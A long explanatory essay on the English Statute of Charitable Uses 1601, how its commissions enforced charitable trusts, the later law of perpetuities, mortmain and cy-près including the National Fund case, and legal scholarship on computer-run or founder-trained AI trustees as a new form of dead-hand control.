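# The Statute of Charitable Uses 1601 and perpetual institutions as a precedent for long-lived AI entities

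## What the statute of 1601 provided and how its commissions worked

The Statute of Charitable Uses is the usual name for an English law of 1601, the *Acte to redresse the Misemployment of Landes Goodes and Stockes* of money given to charity. Under it, local panels of commissioners sat with a jury, questioned the people who held charitable property, and ordered them to apply it as the giver had directed. Lawyers remember the act mostly for its preamble, a list of good purposes from which later judges built a legal definition of charity, but it was the commissions that enforced it. The last of them dates from 1787.

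A charity can outlive its founder by centuries, so English law has long had to deal with institutions whose founders can no longer explain their instructions. This history interests writers on artificial intelligence because an AI system might also hold property, or serve a fixed purpose, without ever dying. Much of their writing draws on dead-hand control and the rule against perpetuities (a limit on how long private owners can tie up property) without naming the 1601 statute. The statute is a separate law that dealt with the narrower problem of making trustees do what they had promised.

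### Uses, trusts and the missing plaintiff

In 1601, a "use" was roughly what lawyers now call a trust. A trustee legally owns property but must apply it for the benefit of others, on terms the founder set when giving it. The ordinary courts recognized the legal owner, while the Lord Chancellor's court, known as Chancery, enforced the trustee's obligation. According to The National Archives' *Records of the Commissioners for Charitable Uses*, the interpretation of uses stayed with Chancery until 1925.

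A charitable use has no named beneficiary who can sue if a trustee cheats. It may benefit "the poor of the parish", none of whom can claim a particular sum, or pay for a bridge. The founder is usually dead, and the founder's heirs may gain if the charity fails. Humphrey Davis left the rents of his land, then £10 a year, to an almshouse for eight poor men. When the lease ran out, his heir let the land again for £40 and went on paying the almshouse £10. Commissioners stopped this in a case of about 1608. The case appears in John Herne's *The Law of Charitable Uses* (1660), a collection made for the clerks and gentlemen who had to run these inquiries.

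Before 1597 a complaint had to go through Chancery in the ordinary way, and *The Political Use of Private Benevolence* (Fishman, 2008) explains why few people bothered. Defendants could object that the petitioners lacked standing, meaning a stake of their own in the matter. A petitioner who lost had to pay the costs. Many endowments were worth less than a lawsuit, so the process best suited a rich petitioner acting on principle, and delay favoured whoever already had the money. Some parishes tried anyway. The legal historian Gareth Jones's chapter *The Statutes of Charitable Uses* (2011) gives the example of the parson and churchwardens of a church in Milk Street, London, who complained to the Lord Keeper that two men had failed to hand over charity money.

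"Dead hand" translates *mortmain*, the medieval lawyers' word for land held by a body that never dies, such as a monastery or a college. A feudal lord collected payments when a tenant died and an heir took over. A monastery had no heirs, so the payments stopped, and English rulers restricted gifts of land to such bodies from Magna Carta onwards. People now use the phrase more often for dead-hand control, the power a founder exercises after death through terms set while alive. Charitable uses could involve both kinds of dead hand. The act of 1601 loosened the old restriction on gifts of land, because judges read it as validating gifts that the law of mortmain made void. Around 1615, as Herne reports, they upheld a Dr Floyd's gift of land to Jesus College, Oxford, under the act alone.

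### A bad decade and two acts of Parliament

Harvests failed from 1595 to 1597. By Fishman's account, two-fifths of the English population lived below subsistence, people starved in the uplands of Cumbria, and farm prices rose higher in real terms than at any other time between 1260 and 1950. A minority of historians think "crisis" is too strong a word for these years. Parliament responded with the poor laws of 1597 and 1601, which made householders pay a compulsory local tax, the poor rate, for the relief of their own parish. Because householders hated the tax, the government wanted private gifts to pay for as much relief as possible, with the poor rate covering the rest.

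People had reason to hesitate before giving. After Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, patrons and neighbours took endowments of all sizes. The city of York took some for municipal needs. At Nettlebed in Oxfordshire, a widow named Ann Eaton had given a cow to keep a lamp burning before the altar, and she took it back when reformers abolished the lamps. People had complained about trustees embezzling funds before the Reformation, and they continued to do so after it.

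Parliament first attempted a remedy in 1597, blaming "the Lucre and Gayne of somme fewe greedy and covetous persons" (reprinted by Jones as *The Charitable Uses Act, 1597*, 1969). In a speech of May 1818, recorded in Hansard, the politician Henry Brougham traced the bill to a complaint in the Commons that heads of Oxford and Cambridge colleges were pocketing college property. The Lords sent the bill back with a clause exempting the universities.

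The 1601 act replaced that law and kept most of it, including the exemption. The main change was that people under investigation could now object to individual jurors. Fishman argues that Parliament did not renew the earlier act mainly because it lacked this right. The drafter of the 1601 act was probably Francis Moore, a lawyer and member of the Commons. George Duke credits him as "the Penner thereof" on the title page of *The Law of Charitable Uses* (1676).

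The preamble opens with "Whereas" and recites what the Queen, her ancestors and other "well disposed persons" had given property for. Herne counted twenty-one purposes:

- relief of aged, "impotent" (disabled) and poor people, and care of sick and maimed soldiers and sailors;
- schools, free schools and university scholars, and the upbringing of orphans;
- repair of bridges, ports, havens, causeways, churches, sea-banks and highways;
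- houses of correction, and the relief or ransom of prisoners and captives;
- marriages of poor maids, and help for young tradesmen, craftsmen and "persons decayed";
- help for poor inhabitants with taxes and the cost of equipping soldiers.

Some of these look odd as charity. Fishman, following the historian Blake Bromley, explains them as parts of the government's own programme. A gift towards a house of correction, where the authorities put people who would not work, saved the county the expense. A dowry mattered because officials could force an unmarried woman between twelve and forty into service. Religion hardly appears, since the Crown had confiscated many religious endowments as "superstitious" and donors would have feared further confiscation. Hospitals had their own statutes. Much of the wording resembles a passage in *Piers Plowman*, a fourteenth-century poem in which Truth tells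 rich merchants how to save their souls. Bromley doubts the connection, but Fishman thinks it was a deliberate appeal to Protestant readers, who knew the poem as reforming literature.

In listing charitable purposes, Parliament was describing gifts that people had already made and explaining why they needed protection. It did not enact an exhaustive definition of charity. The list still limited the commissioners' jurisdiction, because the operative clauses gave them authority over property given to the uses "before rehearsed", but judges applied that limit loosely. In 1639 the Lord Keeper and two judges upheld a gift to maintain a preaching minister. They accepted that the statute named no such use, but held that the gift came within its "equity", meaning its general purpose.

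### From complaint to decree

The Lord Chancellor, or at times a Lord Keeper with the same powers, began a case by issuing a commission under the Great Seal. The commission named the bishop of the diocese, his legal officer, and other persons "of good and sounde behavior", in practice mostly country gentlemen. Any four could act. Fishman writes of five commissioners, but the act's wording is "fower or more". Judges held early on that leaving out the bishop made a commission void, though he did not have to attend.

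The commissioners then told the holders of the property what the complaint was and where they would sit. Herne prints a model letter of 1659, about land in Great Chesterford, Essex, which invites the recipients "to make your defence therein, if you shall think it expedient". A second letter instructs the sheriff to bring twenty-four honest men to the sitting. The parties made their objections, at least twelve jurors took the oath, and the jury heard evidence about what the founder had given, for what purpose, and what had become of it. The jury's written findings were called an inquisition. Herne advised clerks to bring a draft of the inquisition to spare the jurors a second meeting, so presumably the parishioners had gathered much of the evidence beforehand.

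The commissioners made a decree based on those findings and sent it under their seals to Chancery for enforcement. Anyone who felt wronged by the decree could complain to the Chancellor, who could annul, reduce, alter or enlarge it. He could award costs against people who complained without good cause, but on Herne's reading a successful complainant recovered no costs. Judges settled in 1626 that once the Chancellor had confirmed a decree, the only recourse was a petition to Parliament.

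This procedure made up for the lack of a plaintiff. Commissioners could proceed, as Brougham pointed out in Hansard, "without any previous complaint at the instance of any party interested in the property." Neighbours could report what they knew without showing that the money was theirs, and a dishonest trustee could no longer win by objecting that they had no interest in it.

### Forty shillings a year for the poor of Woodford

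A case from Essex shows the whole process. Herne prints the decree with only the parties' initials and prints the appeal, with full names, elsewhere in the book. The facts in the two records match.

Sir Henry Leigh made a will in November 1619 that charged a property in Woodford with forty shillings a year, "for ever", payable each Christmas to the poor of the parish. He left the right to collect it to five trustees, including Sir William Martin. Leigh died within weeks, and the poor received nothing. In 1633 Martin bought the property himself, and so owed the money he had a duty to collect. In June 1638 he sold it to a buyer named Parkhurst, who learned of the charge before he had paid the last £1,000 or more of the price.

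The commission was dated 6 March 1638. A jury sat in September and found that the rent had gone unpaid for eighteen years. On 20 November seven commissioners ordered Parkhurst to pay £38 in arrears (nineteen years' worth, although the jury had found eighteen) and £10 towards the cost of the proceedings. They also ordered the surviving trustees to transfer the rent to six new ones. Whenever four of the six had died, the remaining two were to add at least four more "of the best quality then living" in the parish, and their successors were to do the same forever.

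Parkhurst appealed on two respectable legal grounds. Leigh had bought the land in his young sons' names, so strictly he had nothing to give away. And under the ordinary rules, the rent had ceased to exist when Martin, who was entitled to collect it, bought the land it was charged on. The Lord Keeper rejected both arguments early in 1639. He held that Leigh had paid for the land and enjoyed it as owner, which was enough in favour of a charity, and that the commissioners' decree had revived the rent. The charge stayed with the land whoever owned it, but Parkhurst could sue the previous owners for their share.

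Another of Herne's inquisitions describes a weakness of boards that chose their own successors, like the one at Woodford. A trust deed of 1518 had given twenty-four trustees a house and land for the repair of highways and two parish churches. Whenever only eight trustees remained, they were to restore the number to twenty-four, "for evermore". The arrangement was still running when a jury examined it, some time after 1611. By then the trustees had been passing their places to children and relations, so a few families held the trust and other local people of standing were shut out. A handful of trustees ran everything while the rest gave "an implicit consent". They had skipped some years' accounts, altered figures, moved church money to the roads and road money to the church, and allowed the tenant up to forty shillings for a dinner. They also held more than £110 that belonged to the two churches.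 Yet they had rebuilt the house and raised the value of the land, and they claimed nothing as their own. No single theft explains the state of the trust, and it would have been hard to identify the year its problems began.

### What the commissioners could not touch

The commissioners' decrees stood only if they were not "contrarie or repugnante" to the founder's own rules. On appeal, the Chancellor also had to decide according to the founders' "true intente". Herne advised commissioners "strictly to observe and pursue the Will and Intent of the Donor." They could cancel a bad lease, replace trustees and add damages, but they did not hold the power of *cy-près*, which allowed others to decide that a founder's purpose had become foolish and choose a better one.

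The judges enforced the limit strictly. Katherine Banne had granted a rent from her land to the poor of three Kent parishes, and it went unpaid for thirty-six years. In 1628 the judges agreed with the commissioners that Barnard Hide, who then owned the land, owed all of it. But the commissioners, wanting only to make the gift easier to collect, had also given the parishes a right to seize goods if the rent fell behind again. Banne's grant did not include that right, and the judges struck it out as "against the mind of the Donor".

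Judges had more freedom when interpreting a donor's terms. Sir Thomas Fulmerston had left land worth £35 a year for a preacher, a schoolmaster and the poor of Thetford, and had divided the full £35 among them. By 1610 the land brought in £100 a year. The judges reasoned that the charity would have borne the loss if the rent had fallen, so it should receive the gain. They applied the whole increase to Fulmerston's purposes, first by raising stipends and then by supporting more people. They based their decision on what he had meant and did not discuss what Thetford needed in 1610.

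Parliament added some protections for fairness. Nobody who held or claimed the property could sit as a commissioner or juror. A person who had bought charity land for value, honestly and without notice of the charitable use, could keep it, and the commissioners had to pursue the trustee who sold it, or his heirs up to the value of his estate. This protection for buyers could be abused. At Stowmarket in Suffolk, an heir sold charity land to a man named Flick, and the two then obtained a commission themselves. It cleared Flick as an innocent buyer and ordered the heir to pay a small annual sum instead, which he never paid. The parishioners later obtained a second commission, proved that Flick had known of the charitable use all along, and had the land charged again.

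The exemptions did more damage. The act did not reach the Oxford and Cambridge colleges, Westminster, Eton, Winchester, cathedrals, towns with special governors for their charities, or any college, hospital or free school whose founder had appointed "visitors" to inspect it. Parliament evidently assumed that these visitors would prevent abuse, but some were also the trustees who misused the property. Edward VI had given the corporation of Morpeth land worth £20 a year to maintain a schoolmaster, and had made the corporation visitor of the school. The land's value rose to £100 a year, but the corporation went on spending £20. When commissioners summoned it in 1629, it pleaded the exemption. The Lord Keeper let them proceed, because visitors who were also trustees could not claim the exemption. Twenty years later the judges in charge of the Great Seal took the opposite view in a case about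 a school at Chelmsford, whose governors had been letting its land too cheaply. They reversed the commissioners' decree and left the parish to sue in Chancery.

Parliament kept the same exemption when it set up a new inquiry into charities in 1818. Brougham, in *Letter to Sir Samuel Romilly* (1818), complained that almost every considerable charity had a special visitor. One was Pocklington school in Yorkshire, supervised by St John's College, Cambridge. The school had a large income but only one pupil, and its schoolroom was being used as a saw-pit.

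### The record, and the decline

The Crown issued forty-five commissions in the first year, and Fishman, relying on Jones, puts the number of decrees between 1597 and 1625 at over a thousand. The Chancellor had made only one or two decrees a year in such cases over the previous two centuries. Jones attributes the increase to the Chancellors' encouragement, the support of the parishes, and local hearings. Brougham's count of commissions in Hansard starts in 1643 because the earlier registers no longer existed.

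| Period | Commissions | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1643–1660 | 295 | 17 |
| 1660–1678 | 344 | 19 |
| 1678–1700 | 197 | 9 |
| 1700–1746 | 125 | 3 |
| 1746–1760 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1760–1818 | 3 | 0.05 |

These figures count commissions and decrees, not money recovered, and decrees did not always lead to payment. Herne wrote in 1660 that many had "miscarried" because clerks drew them up badly, and that the gentlemen who served had "grown almost weary of well-doing with ill direction". Individual cases give some idea of the sums. Sailors on Drake's and Hawkins's voyages had contributed a few pence a month from their wages for maimed shipmates, and in 1617 Sir Thomas Middleton had to hand over £400 of this money, which he had kept for about twenty years. At Eltham in Kent, commissioners cancelled a fifty-year lease that let highway land worth £11 a year for £3. The surviving inquisitions and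 decrees fill sixty-one bundles, listed in The National Archives' *Commissioners for Charitable Uses*.

It is harder to say whether honest trustees brought in more gifts, as the government had hoped. Wilbur Jordan, who studied wills from ten counties, argued in 1959 that secular giving surged in the early seventeenth century. When critics adjusted his figures for inflation, most of the surge disappeared. Fishman considers the answer "far from clear".

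The civil wars interrupted the commissions, which revived under Charles II and then dwindled. A major reason was that so many decrees were appealed to Chancery that a local hearing no longer saved time. Complainants turned instead to a rival procedure, the "information", in which the Attorney General sued in Chancery at the request of a private person. Jones, in *The Enforcement of Charitable Trusts 1700–1827* (2011), a chapter of his history first printed in 1969, calls the statutory procedure "cumbersome and intolerably slow", but adds that the information proved even slower and more expensive.

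He dates the sealing of the last commission to 1787. Its commissioners finished their inquiry only in 1803, and a decree followed in 1804. The other side filed objections, counsel argued them at length, and by 1808 the case was ready for judgment. When Brougham described the case to the Commons in May 1818, there was still no judgment, although it had stood first on the Lord Chancellor's list for four years.

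## How charities came to last forever and how the law kept them changeable

### From a list to a definition

The commissions died out, but judges kept using the preamble. By 1800, when a family disputed a will, judges were consulting the preamble's list to decide whether the gift was charitable.

Lawyers usually cite *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) for the rule that a trust with no named beneficiary must, with few exceptions, have a charitable purpose. Ann Cracherode had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved of, and her next of kin challenged the gift. Sir William Grant, a senior Chancery judge, held that a purpose was charitable if the 1601 statute listed it or if it came by analogy within the statute's "spirit and intendment". Benevolence and liberality covered far more than that, so the trust was not charitable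 and needed some person in whose favour a court could enforce it. It had none, and the next of kin took the money. Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805.

Income tax gave people another reason to argue about the definition of charity. In *Pemsel* (1891), the treasurer of the Moravian Church claimed the exemption for charities on rents that paid for missions abroad. The tax authorities replied that ordinary people understood charity as relief of the poor. The House of Lords preferred the legal meaning, and Lord Macnaghten sorted charitable purposes into four groups: the relief of poverty, the advancement of education, the advancement of religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community. To fall within the last group, a new purpose had to be useful and also resemble something in the preamble, or something judges had already accepted by analogy with it.

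These chains of analogy could grow long. The preamble lists the repair of churches. Judges extended that to churchyards, then to burial grounds in general, and in 1967 the House of Lords held that a society promoting cremation was charitable. Courts could also overturn earlier decisions. In 1895 a judge held that campaigning against experiments on live animals was charitable, and the House of Lords rejected that view in 1947.

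Parliament repealed the 1601 act in 1888 but copied its preamble into the new statute, where it stayed until 1960. Parliament first enacted a general definition of charity in the Charities Act 2006. The definition had twelve headings, including amateur sport, human rights and animal welfare, and a thirteenth for other purposes that the old law recognized. The Charities Act 2011 repeats the list, so judges can still reason from the 1601 preamble, although it is no longer law.

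### What charities escape, and what they do not

The rule against perpetuities stops private owners from leaving the ownership of property uncertain for generations. In its classic form, it requires that entitlement to the property become certain, or "vest", no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive at the time of the gift.

An example adapted from the Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) shows how strict this was. A father dies in 1900 and leaves a house to whichever child of his daughter Anne first becomes a doctor. Anne has no children yet. If she lived until 1940, the period would end 21 years later, in 1961, but a son born in 1935 might not qualify until 1970. Judges would have treated the gift as void from 1900, without waiting to see what happened, because it could conceivably vest too late. If the father had chosen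 Anne's first child to reach 21, the gift would have been valid, since no child of hers could reach that age more than 21 years after her death.

In 1964 Parliament told judges to wait and see whether a gift vested in time. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* then replaced the old period with a fixed 125 years.

Charities are only partly exempt from the rule against perpetuities, though people often describe them as simply exempt. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008) treats it as a rule against remoteness of vesting, which means it limits how long a right may stay uncertain. A trust whose beneficiaries are all certain can outlast that period. A separate rule limits how long trusts set up for a purpose can last. *The rule against perpetual trusts* warns that lawyers sometimes use the same name for both rules, which causes much of the confusion.

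Charitable trusts are exempt from the limit on duration and may last forever, but a trust to maintain a gravestone, one of the few non-charitable purposes that judges allow, is valid only for a limited time, as the *Explanatory Notes* confirm.

A gift to charity can still fail for remote vesting, which means that the charity's right to it might arise too late. In 1894 a judge struck down a bequest of £100 a year to a volunteer corps, the Central London Rangers, payable "on the appointment of the next lieutenant-colonel", because the appointment might come too late. Yet in 1872 judges had upheld a gift to build almshouses whenever somebody provided the land, even though that might never happen. Zacaroli (2020), in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, explains that the woman who wanted almshouses had dedicated her money to charity at her death and postponed only its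 use, whereas the Rangers had no right to anything until the appointment.

Once one charity has the property, it can pass to another, however much later. A donor had given money to the corporation of Reading for charities in the town, on the condition that it would pass to Christ's Hospital, a school, if Reading neglected the trust for a year. Reading neglected the trust about two centuries after his death. Lord Cottenham let the school have the fund, reasoning that the property was no more tied up in one charity's hands than in another's. Parliament kept this exception in 2009. A founder can use it to give a second charity a reason to watch the first.

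The 2009 act removed the special limits on how long a private trust may save up its income, but a charitable trust can normally save up its income for only 21 years or until the founder's death.

An article in The Conversation traces the rule against perpetuities to the reign of Henry VIII and says that Elizabeth I "codified" an informal exception for charities in 1601. The 1601 act contains no such exception, sets no date by which an interest must vest, and mentions no rule from which charities might need an exemption. Lawyers at the time did complain about "perpetuities", but they meant family settlements that no heir could break. Lawyers now usually date the modern rule to the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682, in which Lord Nottingham upheld a family settlement because the uncertainty in it would end within a lifetime. Judges did not settle the additional 21 years allowed after a lifetime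 until 1833. They did use the 1601 act to save gifts from the mortmain laws, and later writers may have confused that favour with an exemption from the rule against perpetuities.

### Mortmain, cy-près and a weak commission

Parliament withdrew much of the favour in the Mortmain Act of 1736 because its members feared that dying people would give land to charity and disinherit their families. The act barred people from leaving land to charity by will. Living donors could still give land, but only by a deed made before two witnesses at least a year before the donor died. They also had to part with the land at once. The Oxford and Cambridge colleges obtained an exemption, as they had in 1601.

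The act led judges to widen the definition of charity. A charitable gift of land was now void, so relatives who wanted the land argued that the gift was charitable, and judges who sympathized with them stretched the definition. In 1801 Chancery found a proposed botanical garden charitable, so the gift of land for it failed. Modern charities benefit from some precedents that judges set to defeat charitable gifts. Parliament allowed gifts of land by will again in 1891, on condition that the charity normally sold the land within a year, and abolished the remaining mortmain law in 1960.

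Mortmain law controlled only how property came into charity. When a charity's purpose had gone out of date, Chancery could change it through *cy-près*, a power that the commissioners of 1601 had lacked, but it did so sparingly. Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, lists the old grounds: the purpose had failed at the outset, had become impossible, or had left the charity with more money than it needed. Even then, the new purpose had to be, in Lord Cottenham's words, "as near as possible to the object that has failed."

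Cottenham was speaking in a case about Thomas Betton, who in the 1720s had left half the income of his estate to ransom British slaves in North Africa. By the nineteenth century there were no such slaves to ransom and the money had piled up. The House of Lords let it go to charity schools, which Betton had supported elsewhere in his will. In 1873 another judge refused to let funds for imprisoned debtors go to a school for convicts' children, because he found "no trace" of any wish to help children or education.

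The case of the Campden charities in Kensington led to a broader approach. In 1643 Lady Campden had left money to buy land worth £10 a year, half for the poor and half to apprentice poor boys. By 1881 the village had become a rich London suburb and the income had passed £2,000. The Charity Commissioners proposed to spend it on hospitals, pensions, schooling and evening classes as well. Some parishioners objected, correctly, that the parish still had plenty of poor people who could receive the money in the old way. The Court of Appeal approved the scheme anyway. Lord Justice James thought that following the exact terms of the gift would exclude most of the poor whom Lady Campden had meant to help.

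Parliament took up this idea in 1960, when it allowed a change wherever the original purpose had stopped being a "suitable and effective" use of the property, given the spirit of the gift. In 2006 it required courts to consider present social and economic circumstances as well. It also told judges choosing a new purpose to weigh the spirit of the gift, the new purpose's closeness to the original, and the need for the charity to be useful now.

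Someone still had to start the process, and many charities were too small to afford a lawsuit. Brougham's inquiry, which began in 1818, had surveyed nearly 29,000 charities by 1837, including many of these small ones. In 1853 Parliament set up a permanent Charity Commission, which could ask questions, demand accounts and advise trustees, but had to go through a judge or Parliament to remake a charity. From 1860 the commissioners could make schemes themselves. For a charity with an income above £50 a year, though, they generally had to wait for its trustees to ask, and the trustees most in need of correction were presumably the least likely to do so. The modern Commission has much stronger powers and shares the *cy-près* jurisdiction with the courts.

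### The quarrel over endowments

Some critics thought perpetual endowments were unjustified even if the law could change them. The French economist Turgot, writing in the *Encyclopédie* in 1757, argued that founders could neither pass on their zeal to the people who would run their foundations nor foresee what society would need. If everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to plough up the graves to feed themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in 1833 that the state should respect a founder's wishes for about as long as a sensible person can see ahead, and after that should be free to redirect the money. Arthur Hobhouse, a former charity commissioner, went further in *The Dead Hand* (1880). He wanted living people always to have authority over how charitable property was used, and saw no reason for the public to accept every gift on the giver's terms.

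The most thorough recent attack is the philosopher Lam's *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019). Lam imagines a country where people can leave instructions for casting their votes in every election after they die. Nearly everyone would reject this, because the dead do not live with the results, cannot learn anything new, and would dilute the votes of the living. Lam argues that the same reasons apply to wealth. He adds that business law already follows them, since a company's founder cannot leave orders that forbid it to trade with Japan after the founder dies. Yet American donors have been able to bind money to a park for white people only, or to a professorship in parapsychology. Lam concludes that the dead have no rights over property, and that whatever respect we owe their wishes comes from the interests of the living.

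The comparison with voting is not quite fair, because a dead person's vote would compete directly with a living person's, whereas a founder could have spent the money and left nothing. Lam's better point is that an invested endowment keeps gaining new wealth, all of it governed by the instructions of someone who knew nothing of the world that produced it.

Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, complain that both sides argue too much about how long control should last and too little about what kind it is. A founder may try to dictate how people use property, how trustees invest it, or who receives it, and these cause different problems. Distinguishing kinds of control also helps in comparing charities. Of two purposes dating from 1643, "relieve the poor of Kensington" has remained much more useful than "apprentice poor boys of Kensington".

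Mill gave the best defence of endowments when he returned to the subject in 1869. He argued that independent funds can support ideas that neither the market nor the current majority will pay for, and that a society would try fewer things if only the government funded public purposes. He still wanted the state to be able to revise an endowment after a time. Judges also say that people may stop giving if they expect courts to override their wishes, and Lewison takes this worry seriously. There is little evidence on whether promising perpetuity brings in more gifts. Even if it does, that is a better reason for a lasting commitment to a broad purpose than for detailed instructions.

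### The National Fund

A recent English case tested these arguments on a charity whose money nobody had stolen. In January 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in Barings bank, anonymously gave £500,000 towards paying off the national debt. Barings was to invest it and keep adding the income until the fund, alone or with other money, could pay off the whole debt. Farrer hoped the growing fund would persuade other rich men to contribute.

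Parliament had restricted long accumulations after Peter Thellusson's will of the 1790s directed trustees to save up the income of his fortune while his living descendants received nothing. The restriction was an obstacle for Farrer until Parliament made an exception for him in December 1927. Its members considered a 100-year cap but decided against it.

| | 1928 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| National Fund | £536,384 | £512.2 million |
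| National debt | £7.6 billion | £2,004 billion |
| Fund as a share of the debt | 0.007% | 0.026% |

The fund grew about 950-fold, helped by later gifts, while the debt grew about 260-fold. If both had kept growing at those rates, the fund would have matched the debt in roughly another 600 years.

The plan was less foolish in 1928 than it looks now. The government was then committed to repaying the debt. An economist who gave evidence to the court ran 10,000 projections based on what people knew in 1928, assuming the debt stayed the same size, and found that in all reasonable cases the fund would eventually have covered it. Then another world war broke out, and governments gave up the policy of repayment.

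The trustees could release part of the money in a national emergency, but they had to keep back a substantial part and could not change the purpose. No beneficiary was waiting to be paid. According to the barristers' chambers Serle Court, the trusteeship passed from Barings to Barclays and then to a company called Zedra, and the Attorney General did not ask for a new scheme until 2018. From 1986 the trustee's fee was a percentage of the fund's value, so the trustee had no financial reason to hurry.

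Descendants of Farrer's sisters then claimed the money for the donors' families, arguing that the trust had failed. Zacaroli rejected the claim because the purpose had been achievable in 1928 and had become impossible only later. When a donor has given money to charity outright, a later failure does not return it to the heirs, so Zacaroli was free to redirect the money.

The Attorney General wanted to pay the fund towards the debt immediately, while Zedra wanted to turn it into a charity that would make grants across the country. Experts estimated that the Attorney General's plan would cut interest payments by £5.6 million a year, enough to spend another £1.19 on each primary-school pupil. Zedra's counsel called the plan "a futile, symbolic gesture". Zacaroli (2022) nevertheless chose it in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision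 in November 2023.

Lewison accepted that grants could do "real good" and that the effect on the debt would be negligible. But the court had to find a suitable purpose for this particular gift, not the best use of £600 million, and Farrer had wanted to relieve the nation of debt. Under the modern law, a judge can replace a founder's purpose only after it has failed, and may then choose a purpose closer to what the founder wanted over a much more useful one.

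### Names without visions, and families without limits

American experience seems to be the opposite. In *Immortal Longings* (2023), the legal historian Lawrence Friedman surveys how people try to outlast their deaths. Adam Hirsch, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in 2025, concludes from it that charitable trusts in the long run preserve founders' names, "not their visions or personalities." American courts can usually alter a failed trust only if the founder had a general charitable intention, but Friedman finds that they readily infer one even when it is improbable. They have removed racial restrictions that bigoted founders plainly wanted. Friedman's essay is a historian's judgement, not a count of cases, but one of Lam's examples fits it well. Paul Smith's College in New York needed money, and a donor offered $20 million if it would add her name to the founder's. The courts made the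 college keep its original name. Farrer's case was the reverse, since for 92 years the public knew his purpose but not his name.

Most American states have given private families something close to the permanence of charities. Delaware repealed the rule against perpetuities for everything except land in 1995, and Alaska followed in 1997. Other states then competed for rich families' business. By 2022, forty states had ended or limited the rule, according to The Conversation. Britain's Parliament only relaxed the rule in 1964, though Lam lists that change as a repeal.

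The result is the "dynasty trust", which can support one family's descendants indefinitely, out of reach of their creditors and free of tax at each death. A founder can require heirs to enter a particular occupation or keep to a particular religion. These trusts lack the public benefit that judges had demanded in return for perpetuity. Friedman doubts that they will give their founders much influence after death, and notes that Thellusson's fortune had grown only slightly in 63 years. Hirsch adds that American lawmakers now let courts modify private trusts when circumstances change. He links this reform to the one that allowed perpetual family trusts, because the living would find outdated conditions in such a trust as hard to tolerate as those in an old charity.

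## Trusts run by computers and AI trustees

*Can Bossy Billionaires Now Boss Forever?* (Inequality.org, 2012) reported on a paper by the legal scholar Michael Vincent, who thought that the founder of a perpetual family trust could soon replace its trustees with a computer. Vincent was attacking the standard answer to worries about dead-hand control, which is that living trustees can soften terms that later generations find intolerable.

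### The robo-trust and the algorithmic dead hand

In Vincent's "robo-trust", a descendant who wants money has no trustee to win over and must appeal to a program. The program analyses what the person says and uses face-recognition software to judge whether they mean it. It then decides whether to pay after considering their income, net worth, marital status, religion and general life history. Vincent thought the first computer-run trust might "already be waiting in a safe deposit box".

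The software worried him because so many states had abolished the rule against perpetuities. A program could now apply one person's values to a growing fortune for centuries. He wanted Congress to restore the rule, as did Lawrence Waggoner, an emeritus law professor at the University of Michigan. Waggoner blamed its repeal on a 1986 federal tax change, which made long trusts more valuable to rich families and gave bankers and lawyers a reason to lobby against the old limits.

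Restoring the rule against perpetuities would shorten a robo-trust's life without changing how it made decisions. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy estimates that the classic rule limited trusts to roughly a hundred years. Under that limit, a grandchild could still be subject to a program's decisions for life. The rule would have even less effect on a computer-run charity, since charitable trusts were always allowed to last forever.

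Zachary Catanzaro, a law professor in Florida, argues in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (2024) that language models, combined with the personal data that companies now harvest, give the dead more control over property and heirs than they have ever had. An ordinary trust deed contains only what the founder thought to write down. Catanzaro worries about "technologically embodied intentionality", meaning that a founder's intentions could go on operating in a machine after the founder dies. He says the lawmakers who relaxed the old rules did not foresee this.

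He predicts property that nobody can sell, extreme concentration of wealth, and heirs who cannot run their own lives. He calls the result a "Necrocracy", or rule by the dead. He wants lawmakers to reconsider how they have weakened the rule against perpetuities, including its strict formalism, and other limits on dead-hand control. Strictness has a practical advantage here because a judge applying the old rule could strike down a gift at the outset, without having to predict how a program would behave in eighty years.

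The prediction about unsellable property is less convincing, because trustees can usually sell land and reinvest the money, and software could do the same unless the founder had forbidden it. Catanzaro is concerned with heirs and private wealth, and his abstract mentions neither charitable trusts nor the statute of 1601.

### An AI trained on the founder

Some estate lawyers see the same technology as a service to clients. In September 2012, *The Virtual Clone Trustee*, an article by Avi Kestenbaum and two colleagues in the American trade magazine *Trusts & Estates*, proposed a computer program that would serve as trustee as the client's immortal clone. Blum, a Texas estate lawyer, wrote in *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* that they planned to base the program on inkblot tests, personality questionnaires and observation of the client's daily behaviour. Blum replied with ten tips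 for helping human trustees succeed.

Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the law firm McGuireWoods, described a newer version of this idea in the same magazine in May 2025. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) calls it "settlor-trained AI" (the settlor is the trust's founder). The founder would supply emails, texts, journals, social media posts and answers to hypothetical questions, and trustees could then ask the program what the founder would have wanted.

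One of Murphy's examples is Beryl Buck, who left her fortune to charity for the needy of one California county. Its value then soared. The trustees considered spending some of it in other counties, and the courts had to work out whether she would have agreed. Another example is the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer, who told his family to keep *The World* for higher motives than profit, but it began to lose money after his death. Murphy asks, "What if you could just call up" Buck or Pulitzer?

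Such a program might serve founders better than detailed instructions do. Jotwell describes the scholars Pennell and Weisbord's "dead hand paradox," in which the more founders try to micromanage, the less likely they are to get what they want. For example, a trust that must pay out income can make a seriously ill beneficiary ineligible for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. A program that took account of why the founder had set up the trust might stop the payments instead of rigidly following the instructions.

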